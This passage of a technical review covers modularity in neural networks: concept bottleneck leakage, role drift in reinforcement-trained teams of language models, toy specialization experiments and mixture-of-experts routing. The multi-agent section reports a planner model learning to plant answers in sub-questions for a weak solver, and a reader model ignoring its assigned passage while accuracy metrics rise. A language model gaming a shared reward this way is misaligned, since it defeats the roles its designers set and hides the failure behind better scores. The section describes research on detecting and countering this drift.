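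Information also reached modules through the words. In a modern language model, the internal representation of "car" in the phrase "red car" already reflects the word "red". The "find" module can therefore look for red cars directly, which leaves nothing for the "filter" module to do. The researchers prevented this by blanking out the words that a module was not supposed to use. Separately, they pretrained "find" and "filter" on another dataset with labels for the correct boxes.

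| Version of the network | Sentences judged correctly | Match with the experts' boxes (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Plain sum | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Graph counter | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Graph counter, other words blanked out | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Graph counter, pretrained on labelled boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Graph counter, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The best version was 2.5 percentage points less accurate but matched the experts about four times as well, though its score was still only about half the maximum. Scores were much higher for common objects than for rare ones, averaging 0.71 for finding dogs and 0.05 for finding safety pins.

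A second test, on questions about written passages, measured the mismatch between a module's output and the correct words, so lower numbers are better. Training some modules on automatically generated labels for numbers and dates cut the mismatch from 11.2 to 6.5, and the score on the final answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. What a module learns to do also depends on which other modules are available. Removing the modules for sorting and comparing raised the mismatch to 8.4. Without a module to pick the longest touchdown, "find" had to pick it directly instead of listing all the touchdowns.

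It is less clear whether faithful modules make a network better at new kinds of question. When Subramanian and colleagues trained networks on questions about maximums and tested them on questions about minimums, supervising the modules raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. But in their image experiments, the more faithful networks generalized no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best.

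### Concepts that every answer must pass through

A concept bottleneck model has two modules in a chain. A concept module turns an image into scores for concepts that people have chosen, such as "black wings", and a label module predicts the answer from those scores alone. A user who spots a wrong score can correct it and see how the answer changes. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 10 clinical signs and to recognize 200 species of bird from 112 visible attributes. They compared three ways to train the modules:

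- **Independent:** the concept module learns to predict the true concepts, the label module learns to predict the answer from the true concepts, and the two meet only after training.
- **Sequential:** the concept module learns first, and the label module then learns from its scores. This has the same effect as a stop-gradient between them.
- **Joint:** both modules learn together.

In joint training, the loss for an image $x$ with true concepts $c$ and true answer $y$ is

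$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda\,L_C\big(g(x),\,c\big)$$

where $g$ is the concept module, $f$ is the label module, $L_Y$ and $L_C$ are the losses on the answer and on the concepts, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count.

| Training | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes | Error in X-ray grade (scale of 0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
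| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| No concepts | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |

In the table, joint training gave better answers and equally good concepts for the birds, but Koh and colleagues found a drawback when they corrected the scores. Supplying the true values of two clinical signs cut the error in X-ray grades from above 0.4 to about 0.3, but when they supplied all ten, the independently trained model did best. In a joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$, supplying the true concepts made the grades slightly worse, because its label module had learned to rely on something in the scores other than the concepts.

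Researchers call this extra information leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a toy task in which the answer is yes if either of two concepts is present. Suppose a model's score for concept 1 is 0.9 when concept 1 is present, 0.4 when only concept 2 is present, and 0.1 when neither is. Rounding the score always correctly shows whether concept 1 is present. But the score also reveals the answer, since both 0.9 and 0.4 mean yes. The label module can then predict the answer without using the score for concept 2, in which case a user who corrects that score doesn't change the prediction.

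To measure this, Parisini and colleagues compare how much the predicted concept and the true concept each reveal about the answer:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer, and $I$ is how much of that uncertainty is removed by knowing the concept. If each toy concept is present half the time, independently of the other, knowing the true value of concept 1 removes 38% of the uncertainty. The leaky score removes all of it, so its leakage is 0.62. A companion measure makes the same comparison for what one concept's score reveals about the other concepts.

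Leakage can be severe even in a model with perfect accuracy. On a dataset of 3D shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained two joint models, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, that both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When they replaced the scores with the true concepts, answer accuracy stayed at 100% for the first model but fell to about 33% for the second.

They traced leakage to several causes. It was worse when $\lambda$ was small, when the scores could carry more detail than the yes-or-no concepts they represented, and when the label module was too simple for the task. It was also worse in 14 of 15 comparisons when the list of concepts was incomplete, so that even perfect concepts were not enough to determine the answer. Raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

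Blocking the gradient is not enough to prevent leakage. Parisini and colleagues note that sequentially trained models leak about as much as jointly trained ones, although in sequential training no gradient from the answer reaches the concept module. A concept module might be more confident that a crow has black wings than that a blackbird does, and the label module can learn to use that difference. How the receiving module uses a signal can therefore change what the signal means to the system, even when the sending module never adapts.

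A direct way to expose leakage is to make the concepts useless and see whether the model still works. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used datasets in which the concepts were irrelevant to the answer. Accuracy was high with continuous scores, but rounding the scores to yes or no lowered it to near 50%, the rate expected from guessing. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead retrains each model on concept labels shuffled among the images. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. LF-CBM, which uses continuous concept scores, leaked strongly because its label module could infer the class from those scores.

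Rounding is most reliable when combined with independent training. Parisini and colleagues found essentially no leakage in models that used both. In independent training, the label module learns only from true concepts, so it cannot learn a hidden code. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that leakage may remain a problem whatever form the concepts take.

A gentler way to reduce leakage is to compress the signal. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalizes the information the concepts carry about the image while preserving their information about the answer. It reports much less leakage and higher accuracy across six kinds of bottleneck model and three datasets, so compressing the signal does not always make a model worse.

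### Whether some leakage is acceptable

When the list of concepts is incomplete, removing all leakage can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports results for bird classifiers trained with only 22 attributes. An independently trained model, with minimal leakage, recognized 47.6% of the birds, compared with 73.3% for a model that had 500 additional signals with no assigned meaning.

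The second model also had an extra loss that scored its answers after the true concepts had replaced the predicted ones. This trained the label module to use the concepts whenever they were available. The model responded well to corrections, and its concept predictions were about as accurate as those of the independent model. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five signals with the most weight in each model. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as for two independent models started from different random values. Without the extra loss, only 2.0 matched.

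Espinosa Zarlenga calls this benign leakage. There is good evidence that a user can still steer such a model, but the concepts do not fully explain its answers, since much of the extra accuracy must come from the unnamed signals. Parisini and colleagues conclude instead that a task is not suited to a concept-based model if the concepts are incomplete and nobody can supply the missing ones. They disagree largely about whether a readable interface has to carry everything that determines the answer or only has to respond properly when someone edits it.

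A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. The ECBM predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so leaked information would do little to improve its predictions.

### Text between agents that share a reward

Text seems like a safer interface. People can read it, and gradients cannot pass through it, because the choice of a word is all or nothing and so not differentiable. But a team of language models can still learn from a shared reward, by reinforcement learning: the models write messages, the team receives a reward if its final answer is right, and training makes the messages that preceded a high reward more likely. For a model with parameters $\theta$ that writes message $m$ with probability $\pi_\theta(m \mid x)$ after input $x$,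 the gradient of the expected reward $J$ is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid x)\big]$$

The reward $R$ depends on what the next model does with the message. Suppose a planner can send a solver either a proper sub-question, after which the team is right 30% of the time, or a question with the answer planted in it, after which the team is right 90% of the time. If the planner plants answers with probability $p$, and $\theta$ is the log-odds of doing so, the gradient is

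$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = (0.9 - 0.3)\,p(1-p)$$

This is positive for any $p$ between 0 and 1, so training keeps pushing the planner toward planting answers. If a better solver answered 80% of proper sub-questions correctly, the push would be a sixth as strong. The solver's weakness therefore changes the planner's messages, even though no gradient passes between the two.

Researchers saw the effect before large language models were common. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) studied agents that first learned natural language and then received rewards for success in a translation game, in which one agent's text was the other's input. Their language drifted from ordinary usage. Adding a reward for text with high probability under a language model improved the grammar somewhat but did not preserve the meaning. Tying the words to images helped preserve it.

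Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) tried a different remedy in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*. They repeatedly copied an agent, trained the copy on the task, and then trained the original to imitate samples of the copy's language. This reduced drift and improved performance on the task.

### Role drift in teams of language models

*Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker, 2026) measured what a shared reward does to language models with assigned roles. In one system, a model with 7 billion parameters splits a hard question into sub-questions, and a solver with 0.5 billion parameters answers them. The share of sub-questions that contained the answer to the original question rose from 14% before reinforcement learning to 60% afterwards. The researchers deliberately chose a weak solver to imitate systems in which a capable model plans and a cheap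 one executes, and they note that this choice increases the pressure to drift from the assigned roles.

In Cao and colleagues' other system, a reader answers yes-or-no questions from a retrieved passage. To test whether the reader used the passage, they replaced it with one that implied the opposite answer. For example, when the question was whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state, the new passage put Mount Diablo in Nevada. The reader gave the answer implied by the new passage 86% of the time before training but only 54% afterwards, close to the roughly 51% expected from guessing. The passages still meant the same thing, but the reader had come to answer from memory. Accuracy on the original task rose in both systems, so it would not have revealed the problem.

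Their remedy, Role Anchor, uses the instructions that define each role. It measures how much those instructions change the model's probability for each possible next token $v$, compared with a neutral prompt:

$$u(v) = \log p(v \mid \text{role prompt}) - \log p(v \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

Role Anchor adds a penalty during training that keeps these differences close to their starting values, while leaving the model's predictions free to improve in other ways. It kept both measures of drift near their original levels. In the question-splitting system, it also removed 86% of the gain in accuracy. Cao and colleagues conclude that most of the gain had come from planted answers. This is plausible, though a penalty can also hold back legitimate learning. Their analysis of the gradients suggests that the penalty mainly steered training away from the drift. The method assumes that the model followed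 its role reasonably well before training.

A shared reward can also leave one agent with almost nothing to do. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a team in which one agent plans and monitors while the other does the reasoning. They measured each agent's influence by hiding its message and recording how much the next message's probabilities changed. After joint training, the reasoning agent had much less influence, and it often left its turn blank or just summarized the plan. The team's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.0 to 74.4.

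Part of the cause was the training formula, not the shared reward itself. The formula divided each conversation's contribution by its number of turns, which favoured short conversations, and conversations were shorter when an agent was idle. Removing the division helped but did not fully solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues also rewarded messages that influenced later steps and taught the reasoning agent to discard bad work and start again. The full method scored 78.4.

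Agents that share a reward can still keep distinct roles. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave each agent a reward for its own job as well as the team's reward. In a programming team, for example, the coder earned a reward when its code passed tests, and the tester earned one when a correct reference program passed the tests it had written. On a planning task, the trained team was 96% accurate, and swapping the two agents' trained models cut its accuracy to 6%. The models had clearly become different from each other, but co-adaptation could also explain the drop.

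Training methods in late 2026 still vary widely in how closely they supervise the messages. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) scores each part of a message, such as a shared fact or a question, and applies the reward to the words in that part. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains all its agents on one collective signal and lets them learn their own roles. It notes that other teams train only the planner and freeze the workers.

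Wording can drift even within a single model that reasons in text before answering. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that rewarding only the final answer puts no limit on how far the reasoning text can move from human language, whereas training on example texts does limit it. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reachable reward. But their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning, and it grows without limit as a model becomes certain of one answer, so a model could exceed the cap while its reasoning stayed readable. The theorem also doesn't establish how much a given cap would lower the highest reachable reward.

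### The price of a readable signal

Where labels existed, supervising the signal directly often reduced accuracy little or not at all. For the named modules, training on labelled boxes improved the match with human readings without reducing accuracy, and labels for numbers and dates raised accuracy slightly. Role Anchor, which needs no labels for individual messages, reduced accuracy far more in the question-splitting system, but the lost accuracy had depended largely on one model doing the other's job.

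How much a narrower channel reduces accuracy depends on what it leaves out. Replacing the flexible counter with the graph counter lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. In the bird classifier, Koh and colleagues passed on probabilities between 0 and 1 instead of unbounded scores, which made corrections work better but raised the share of wrong species from 19.9% to 22.4%. Accuracy can fall much further when the list of concepts is incomplete. In five datasets where Parisini and colleagues removed concepts, a label module given perfect values for the remaining ones could reach only 66% to 84% accuracy, compared with almost 100% for the full list.

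Separate training had the widest range of accuracy losses. Compared with joint training, it made the X-ray grades only slightly less accurate and added about 4 percentage points to the error on birds. The loss was much larger for the planning agents of Zhao and colleagues, which reached 16% accuracy when trained separately and then put together, against 96% when trained as a team.

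## When separate wiring produces separate functions in controlled experiments

For most real tasks, nobody knows the correct division of labour, so it is hard to measure how far a trained network falls short of it. Researchers therefore build small artificial tasks from known parts and check whether each module learns one of them. In these experiments, separate wiring often fails to produce separate functions. Separate wiring works best when each module sees only the inputs its job requires and has very few connections to the other modules.

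### Tasks made from known rules

Mittal and colleagues built each task from 2 to 32 rules. In the simplest version, each example consists of two numbers and a label that identifies which rule to apply, and each rule is a different weighted sum. One rule might be to add the second number to twice the first, and another to subtract the second from half the first. Other versions apply rules to sequences. A network with as many modules as rules can solve the task by using a different module for each rule.

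They compared four systems, all of which receive both the numbers and the rule label. In the three modular ones, every module $m$ produces an answer $\hat y_m$, and the system adds these up with weights $p_m$ that sum to 1:

$$\hat y = \sum_m p_m\,\hat y_m$$

| System | What sets the weights |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing, since one large network produces the answer |
| Modular | Each module's confidence score, which can depend on the numbers as well as the rule |
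| Modular, routed by rule | A router that sees only the rule label |
| Perfect assignment | The researchers, who give each rule its own module |

Given enough capacity, each system in the table can compute anything that the systems below it can. If the perfect assignment does better than the others, training has failed to find a solution that they could compute.

Mittal and colleagues scored two kinds of failure. One is module collapse, which Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues describe as routing that selects only a few modules and leaves the rest untrained. With $R$ equally common rules and $R$ modules, the collapse score for the least-used module is

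$$C = 1 - R\,\min_m p(m)$$

where $p(m)$ is the module's average share of the weight. The other failure is that the modules share the work evenly but don't divide it by rule. One score for this is

$$S = 1 - \frac{I(m;r)}{\log R}$$

where $I(m;r)$ is how much knowing the active module reveals about the rule. Both scores are 0 at best and 1 at worst. With four rules and four modules, they separate the following cases:

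| Division of labour | Collapse, $C$ | Failure to specialize, $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Each module handles one rule | 0 | 0 |
| All modules contribute equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |
| Two modules handle one rule each, one handles two, one is idle | 1 | 0.25 |

Two more scores measure how far the network is from the nearest one-to-one assignment of modules to rules, and whether a module's workload follows how often its rule occurs. All the scores are based on which modules are active, so they test only selective use, not the other two senses of specialization.

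Across about 20,000 trained models, the system with perfect assignment performed best in most comparisons and learned faster. Its advantage grew with the number of rules. The modular system with learned weights usually beat the monolithic network, but often only slightly, and the monolithic network sometimes did better when there were few rules. Collapse and failure to specialize both got worse as the number of rules increased.

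Restricting the router to the rule label helped a little, but the problems remained. The router then only had to send each label to a different module, so the difficulty must lie largely in training the router and the modules at the same time. Rarely used modules learn little, so an early imbalance in how often modules are used can grow.

If the difficulty is finding the right assignment, better starting weights should help. In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested this on sums of sine waves, each depending on one weighted combination of the inputs. Their theory predicts that a monolithic network needs exponentially more data as the number of inputs grows, but a suitably modular one does not. In practice, a modular network with random starting weights needed more data than a monolithic one.

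Boopathy and colleagues then added a step before ordinary training that chooses each module's input weights. It searches for combinations of the inputs that let the modules fit the data with small weights, on the assumption that wrong combinations need larger weights. This brought the modules close to the true combinations. The network then needed less data than either alternative and did nearly as well as one that started from the true combinations. Letting the task loss adjust the input weights afterwards improved performance further, so joint training could make good use of a division of labour that it had failed to produce on its own.

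A random start does not always hurt performance much. In a non-linear version of the task, the average test loss was 1.30 for the monolithic network, 0.56 for the ordinary modular network and 0.39 for the modular network with the preliminary step. The difference between the two modular networks is about as large as the uncertainty from five runs.

### How many connections modules can share

The modules in these experiments do not exchange signals before the system adds up their answers. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, studied what happens when modules communicate. They connected two sub-networks of 100 neurons each and showed each one an image of a different handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each sub-network can therefore recognize its own digit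 and needs only one bit of information about the other.

There are 10,000 possible connections in each direction. If a fraction $p$ of them exist, a standard measure of structural modularity is

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

which runs from 0 when every connection exists to 0.5 when none do. Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways:

- They passed each sub-network's output through a bottleneck of five neurons, froze everything before the final readout, and retrained the readout to name one of the digits. A specialist should support this for its own digit only.
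- They searched for the 5% of the weights that did best at naming one digit, and counted how many lay in each sub-network.
- They held one digit fixed, varied the other, and measured how similar the sub-network's activity remained. A specialist's activity should hardly change when only the other sub-network's digit does.

The measures agreed that specialization requires very few connections, though not on how few.

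| Connections in each direction | $Q$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,800 | 0.35 | Little or no specialization |
| About 1,100 | 0.40 | Below this number, the weight search starts to find substantial specialization |
| 100 | 0.49 | Below this number, the other two measures start to rise |

In the 2025 version, Béna and Goodman used modules of 25 neurons for the main test and replaced the weight search with ablation, in which they silenced one module and measured the effect on each digit. The main conclusion still held. Specialization was weak even when $Q$ was above 0.4 and rose sharply only when $Q$ was near its maximum.

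The 2025 score also makes it easier to see what the extra connections do. Let $M_{mk}$ be how well module $m$ reveals digit $k$, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy. The score for the whole network is

$$F = \frac{\left|(M_{00}-M_{01})-(M_{10}-M_{11})\right|}{2}$$

Suppose a test network can identify a module's own digit from the module's activity 91% of the time and the other module's digit 55% of the time. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the two values of $M$ are 0.9 and 0.5, and if both modules are alike, $F$ is 0.4. Each module encodes its own digit well, but $F$ is low because each also encodes information about the other's digit. The extra connections therefore mainly undermine containment.

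In the 2025 experiments, specialization disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, since recognizing one then revealed the other. It was stronger when the modules read letters from two different sets. If both modules saw both images, they specialized much less, and mainly when each was too small to recognize two digits. A narrow bottleneck before the output also increased specialization.

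Some networks divided the work in a way that the measures did not detect. When each module had its own readout and the more confident readout determined the answer, one module often determined every answer while the other supplied it with context. Béna and Goodman note that this is arguably specialization too, although the module that determined the answers needed information about both digits and so scored poorly.

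A module can also be specialized during only part of a computation. The networks ran for several time steps, and specialization dropped as soon as modules with many connections began to communicate. It then stayed level if the images were static, but kept falling if fresh noise covered the images at each step, apparently because further communication was still useful.

### What each module can see

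Jarvis and colleagues worked out mathematically when modules specialize, using linear networks with a hidden layer. In one of their tasks, an agent has to reach one of eight objects. Each object has three yes-or-no features, such as whether it is large, and its own identity label. Some outputs depend only on these features, while others are unique to the object.

The general outputs should use only the general features, because that is the part of the task that carries over to new objects. It is also much easier to learn from few examples. Three suitable objects determine the rule, and four chosen at random do so 91% of the time, whereas the full task requires all eight.

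Gradient descent does not keep the two kinds of information apart, because it gives some weight to every input that helps to predict the answer. With $n$ general features and $k$ copies of the identity label, each of strength $r$, the equations imply that the general features contribute this fraction of a general output:

$$\frac{2^n}{2^n + k r^2}$$

With three features and three copies of a label of strength 1, the fraction is 8/11, or 73%. The other 27% comes from identity labels, which are useless for an object the network has never seen. The fraction reaches 100% only when the module receives no identity labels.

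Jarvis and colleagues therefore conclude that modules specialize only under strict conditions. A fully connected network never learns the purely general rule for any dataset of this kind. Separating the hidden layers by type of output helps somewhat, but a module still relies on identity labels if it receives them. Only a network that separates both the inputs and the outputs perfectly learns the rule. They give the example of a module meant to detect the colour red, whose training data includes many red Ferraris. It would also learn to detect the Ferrari logo.

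A test of the theory used images of three handwritten digits, with one set of labels for the separate digits and another for the whole number from 0 to 999. A single network generalized poorly on the separate digits. A network with two parallel halves, one for each set of labels, recognized the separate digits in new images with almost no error. Both halves received the same images, so the inputs did not need to be perfectly separated here. One likely reason is that an image, unlike the inputs in the theory, contains no ready-made label for the whole number.

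With the right inputs, modules can learn the intended functions remarkably well. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, gave each of two modules one input and let shared layers combine their outputs. The target was a bell-shaped surface:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \exp\left(-\frac{x_1^2+x_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each module learned the natural function, squaring its input, apart from a scale factor and a constant that the shared layers can undo. The training data contained only points where the two inputs had the same sign, yet the network was about equally accurate on points where the signs differed. Networks without separate inputs were much less accurate on those points.

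The shared layers, rather than the modules, could have learned the functions. Qian and colleagues tested this with four modules that each had to learn a different function. When the modules were one layer deep, the shared layers did some of the non-linear processing. When the modules had at least two layers, they generally learned the functions themselves, even if the shared part was deeper.

Qian and colleagues also found a way to separate functions without separate wiring. An ordinary, fully connected network learned the same kind of task by mixing the four inputs and unmixing them later. When they added random noise that grew with each neuron's activity, the connections separated into four groups, one for each function. Noise of constant size did not have this effect. The two kinds of noise add different penalties to the average loss:

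$$\text{constant: } \sigma^2\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2 \qquad\qquad \text{activity-dependent: } \sigma^2\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\,|h_j|^{\alpha}$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, $h_j$ is the activity of neuron $j$, and $\alpha$ is 1 or 2. The constant-noise penalty stays the same when a rotation mixes the signals, so keeping them apart doesn't reduce it. In a non-linear network, the activity-dependent penalty favours keeping the signals apart, and engineers can add it directly to the loss instead of injecting noise.

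This method needs a lot of data. To learn that an output depends on one input and not on the others, the network needs examples in which each input varies, so the number of examples required grows exponentially with the number of functions. A designer who already knows which inputs belong together can avoid this requirement by wiring the modules accordingly.

### Specialists in ordinary networks

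Csordás and colleagues used their weight masks to test whether ordinary networks use different weights for different functions and reuse the same weights when a task requires the same function twice.

In one experiment, networks were trained to add or multiply numbers modulo 100, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between, which suggests some specialization. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When a feedforward network kept only the weights for one operation, it tended to perform that operation even when the input asked for the other. A recurrent network tended to give invalid answers instead, so its two operations were probably more entangled.

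The pair of separate sums described earlier tested for reuse. Both sums are the same operation, so the separate weights found there mean that the network had learned addition twice. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the functions are. They argue that a network can reuse an adder only if it can bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same form, which is hard for standard networks to learn.

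They saw the same duplication when a network learned to recognize digits whose pixels were scrambled differently for each task. Relearning the first layer alone could have undone the scrambling, but the network also used new weights in its later layers. It shared more weights only once it began to run out of new ones.

This can be reconciled with Béna and Goodman's finding that a shortage of neurons makes modules specialize, because in both cases the shortage discourages duplication. Two modules that can both recognize the same digit become specialized when the duplicate is removed, whereas a network that has learned the same function twice is left with one copy that several tasks share.

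Ordinary networks can also divide their work by surface patterns instead of underlying rules. Csordás and colleagues trained a network to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions, then looked for the weights it needed when "jump" appeared only on its own. The mask that kept only these weights removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the jump action. The network evidently used the removed weights for particular combinations, even though the same rules govern the combinations of other verbs. In an image classifier, they found weights that mattered almost exclusively to one class. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network misclassified aeroplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds.

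### Specialists from competition

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, produced specialists without telling any module what to specialize in. They divided a layer of an image classifier into groups of neurons. For each image, only the most active group passes on its output, and only that group receives the classification gradient in that layer. An added loss encourages the network to choose confidently for each image and to use all the groups about equally overall:

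$$L_{\text{route}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H\big(q(x_i)\big)}_{\text{uncertainty for each image}} - \underbrace{H(\bar q)}_{\text{evenness of overall use}}$$

Here $q(x_i)$ gives the probability of choosing each module for image $x_i$, $\bar q$ is the average of these probabilities over a batch of $B$ images, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Unlike the classification loss, this loss does not use the class labels.

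The main tests used a small network with four modules in one layer and two datasets of 100 classes each. The information score in the table measures how much the choice of module reveals about the class, and its maximum is about 1.39.

| Method | ImageNet-100 accuracy | Information | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.8% | 0.04 | 47.8% | 0.11 |
| Penalty that clusters the weights | 57.7% | 0.05 | 49.0% | 0.14 |
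| Sparse competition | 57.8% | 0.65 | 48.9% | 0.49 |

Clustering the weights made the wiring more modular but barely changed how well the modules matched the classes. Sparse competition improved the match considerably, with little or no loss of accuracy. Related classes, such as different breeds of dog, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. A learned router did about as well as sparse competition with four modules but did worse with more. With 16, it was 51.0% accurate, compared with 56.8% for sparse competition.

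There is weaker evidence that the modules specialize in what they can do. Rossigneux and Haroun removed each module in turn and measured the loss of accuracy on the classes that mainly used it and on all the others. In the second fully connected layer, the losses were 22.4 and 11.4 percentage points respectively, a gap of 11.0. An ordinary network divided into four arbitrary blocks had a gap of 10.6. In that layer, competition had greatly changed which classes used a module but hardly changed how selectively they depended on it. In the next layer, the gap was 18.2 points, compared with 6.8 in the ordinary network. These figures come from a single training run, and even in the better result, the damage was far from confined to the classes that mainly used the removed module.

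The modules worked alone only when training used one module at a time. When Rossigneux and Haroun applied the same added loss but left all the modules active, the modules still came to favour different classes, but they performed poorly when used one at a time because they had co-adapted.

The method also worked in two stronger image models, ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny, where accuracy stayed within one percentage point of ordinary training. But these models are still small, and the experiments divided at most three layers.

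### Whether the results apply to large models

The networks often failed to learn the correct division of a task, although the tasks divided cleanly and the networks were sometimes given a label for the correct division. A modular design alone is therefore not evidence of specialization in a larger system, where the divisions are less clear.

The size of the problem is much harder to extrapolate. Mittal and colleagues did not tune their training settings, and their systems always had as many modules as rules and blended the answers of all the modules instead of choosing a few. The researchers suggest that load balancing, which large mixture-of-experts models commonly use, might reduce the failures they saw. The threshold of 100 connections comes from one pair of small networks and one task.

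Béna and Goodman suggest that if the usual idea of specialization already has problems in a toy network, it is probably too simple for a complex one, but they also note that a toy task may be too easy to make specialization worthwhile. Their other results do not establish whether modules in a language model would specialize. Differences in vocabulary between subjects should encourage specialization, but shared grammar, arithmetic and general knowledge should discourage it. It is also unclear whether a large model is short of capacity relative to its task, since it has billions of parameters but far more to learn than two digits.

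The condition that Jarvis and colleagues identify is probably the hardest to meet at scale. A designer can give one module the left-hand image and another the right-hand one, but nobody can divide ordinary text so that a medical module receives only what medicine requires, because the same words and numbers also appear in law, chemistry and code.

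## How routers divide work and what load balancing does to it

In a large mixture-of-experts model, a router learns during training which experts should process each token. Both the prediction loss and load balancing shape its choices. Load balancing pushes the router to use all the experts about equally. Some balancing is usually necessary, but how engineers compute it can determine whether experts divide the work by subject.

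### One layer, step by step

By the time a token reaches a mixture-of-experts layer, earlier layers have turned it into a hidden state $h$, a list of numbers that reflects the token and its context. The router is usually a single matrix $W$ with one row for each expert. Multiplying it by the hidden state gives each expert a score:

$$g = Wh$$

The layer picks the set $S$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores, converts those scores into weights $w_i$ that sum to 1, and adds up the experts' outputs $E_i(h)$:

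$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_{j\in S} e^{g_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i\in S} w_i\,E_i(h)$$

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k = 2$. The first two experts process the token, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The other two do nothing, which saves computation. Some designs compute the weights from all the scores before choosing experts, and many add a shared expert that processes every token.

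During backpropagation, the first two experts receive gradients for this token and the other two receive none. The choice of experts has no useful gradient either, because a tiny change in a score almost never changes which experts win. As *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) notes, a router without a balancing loss learns only through the weights of the selected experts. Let $a_i = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\cdot E_i(h)$, which measures how the loss would change if the layer used slightly more of expert $i$'s output. For a selected expert, the chain rule gives

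$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_i} = w_i\Big(a_i - \sum_{j\in S} w_j a_j\Big)$$

Training therefore raises the score of a selected expert that reduces the loss more than the weighted average of the selected experts, but it does not test whether an unselected expert would have done better. With $k = 1$, the single weight is always 1, so the gradient with respect to the expert's score is zero. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* that designers therefore leave out the normalization over selected experts in that case.

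### How a few experts take over

This arrangement can lead to module collapse. An expert that by chance starts with slightly higher scores processes more tokens, so it receives more updates and improves faster. The router then sends it still more tokens, while the other experts stay close to their random starting state.

Mixtures of experts date from 1991, when Robert Jacobs and colleagues trained small networks to compete for training examples. Later systems that ran only a few modules at a time often collapsed into using the same few, and researchers usually responded by penalizing uneven use. *Modular Networks* (Kirsch, Kunze and Barber, 2018) avoided the penalty. Its method stores the best choice of modules found so far for each training example, tries a few alternatives, and keeps whichever predicts the answer best. It then trains the modules on those choices for many steps, and trains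 the router to predict them. An ordinary router doesn't compare alternatives in this way, and doing so requires extra computation.

On a small language-modelling task, Kirsch and colleagues reached a perplexity of 230 when choosing one of 15 modules, compared with 247 for a single fixed module and 423 for an early top-k router. They found that networks that collapsed onto a few modules fitted the data worse than networks that used all their modules, so collapse was a failure of training, not a sign that the task needed only a few modules.

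Training without load balancing doesn't always hurt performance much. Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, trained a language model without balancing, with 64 experts in each layer and 8 active per token. By the end, the busiest expert in a layer processed 89% of the tokens on average, where an even share would be 12.5%. About 24% of the experts received less than a hundredth of an even share. Yet perplexity was 3.23, against 3.21 to 3.22 for the balanced versions. This was a single run of a small model that finished its training on only computer code, so imbalance may do more harm in larger models with more to learn. Engineers also balance the load because they often place experts on different processors, and every processor then has to wait for the busiest one.

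### The load-balancing loss

The standard remedy comes from *Switch Transformers* (2021). It adds a small multiple of the following quantity to the main loss:

$$L_{\text{bal}} = n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i$$

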